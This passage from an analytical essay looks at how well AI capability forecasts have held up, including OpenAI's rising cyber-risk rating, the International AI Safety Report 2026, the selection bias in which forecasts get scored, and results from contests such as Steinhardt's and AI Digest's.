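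The warning came 25 days before the confirmation. That gave OpenAI some time to restrict access, but a city or a hospital could not do much to strengthen its computer systems in that time. At the end of 2024, OpenAI rated its models' cyber risk "low", the lowest of four levels. Less than two years later, the rating had reached the highest level, though OpenAI had revised the framework in between.

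The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that tests before release do not reliably show how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. It describes a slowdown, continued progress at the recent rate and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible up to 2030. That range is too wide to plan around, but the record of narrower forecasts gives little reason to think the report should have been more precise.

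### Which forecasts get counted

Underestimates can be found sooner than overestimates. If someone forecasts the best score by 31 December, a higher score in May shows that the forecast was too low, but nobody can know it was too high until the year is over. Reviews published partway through a year, such as Cotra's and the panel's result for METR's time horizon, will therefore tend to report that progress has beaten expectations. Some of the underestimates for 2026 may be balanced by overestimates that nobody can see yet.

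Some forecasts are also never scored. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* attracted 143 forecasters, but the site annulled the part about FrontierMath Tier 4, so it won't score predictions of one of the year's fastest changes. Forecasters tend to ask about benchmarks that developers are trying to beat, and few comparable records exist for work that is hard to grade, such as running a business.

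In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, predicted the next five years of AI in a blog post. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo got it all right, with some exceptions. American limits on chip exports to China came in 2022 instead of 2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not appear. His record is impressive, but successful forecasters attract attention after the fact, and nobody has collected the other scenarios people wrote in 2021 to see how many failed.

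Contests that fix their questions in advance and score every participant avoid much of this. Steinhardt's contest and AI Digest's survey both did so, and in both the large errors on capability were underestimates, on MATH and MMLU in 2022 and on Cybench in 2025. The 2025 respondents were much closer on the other four benchmarks, and their SWE-bench forecasts were too high. Someone who reacted to the MATH result by doubling every later forecast would have done worse than the 2025 respondents.
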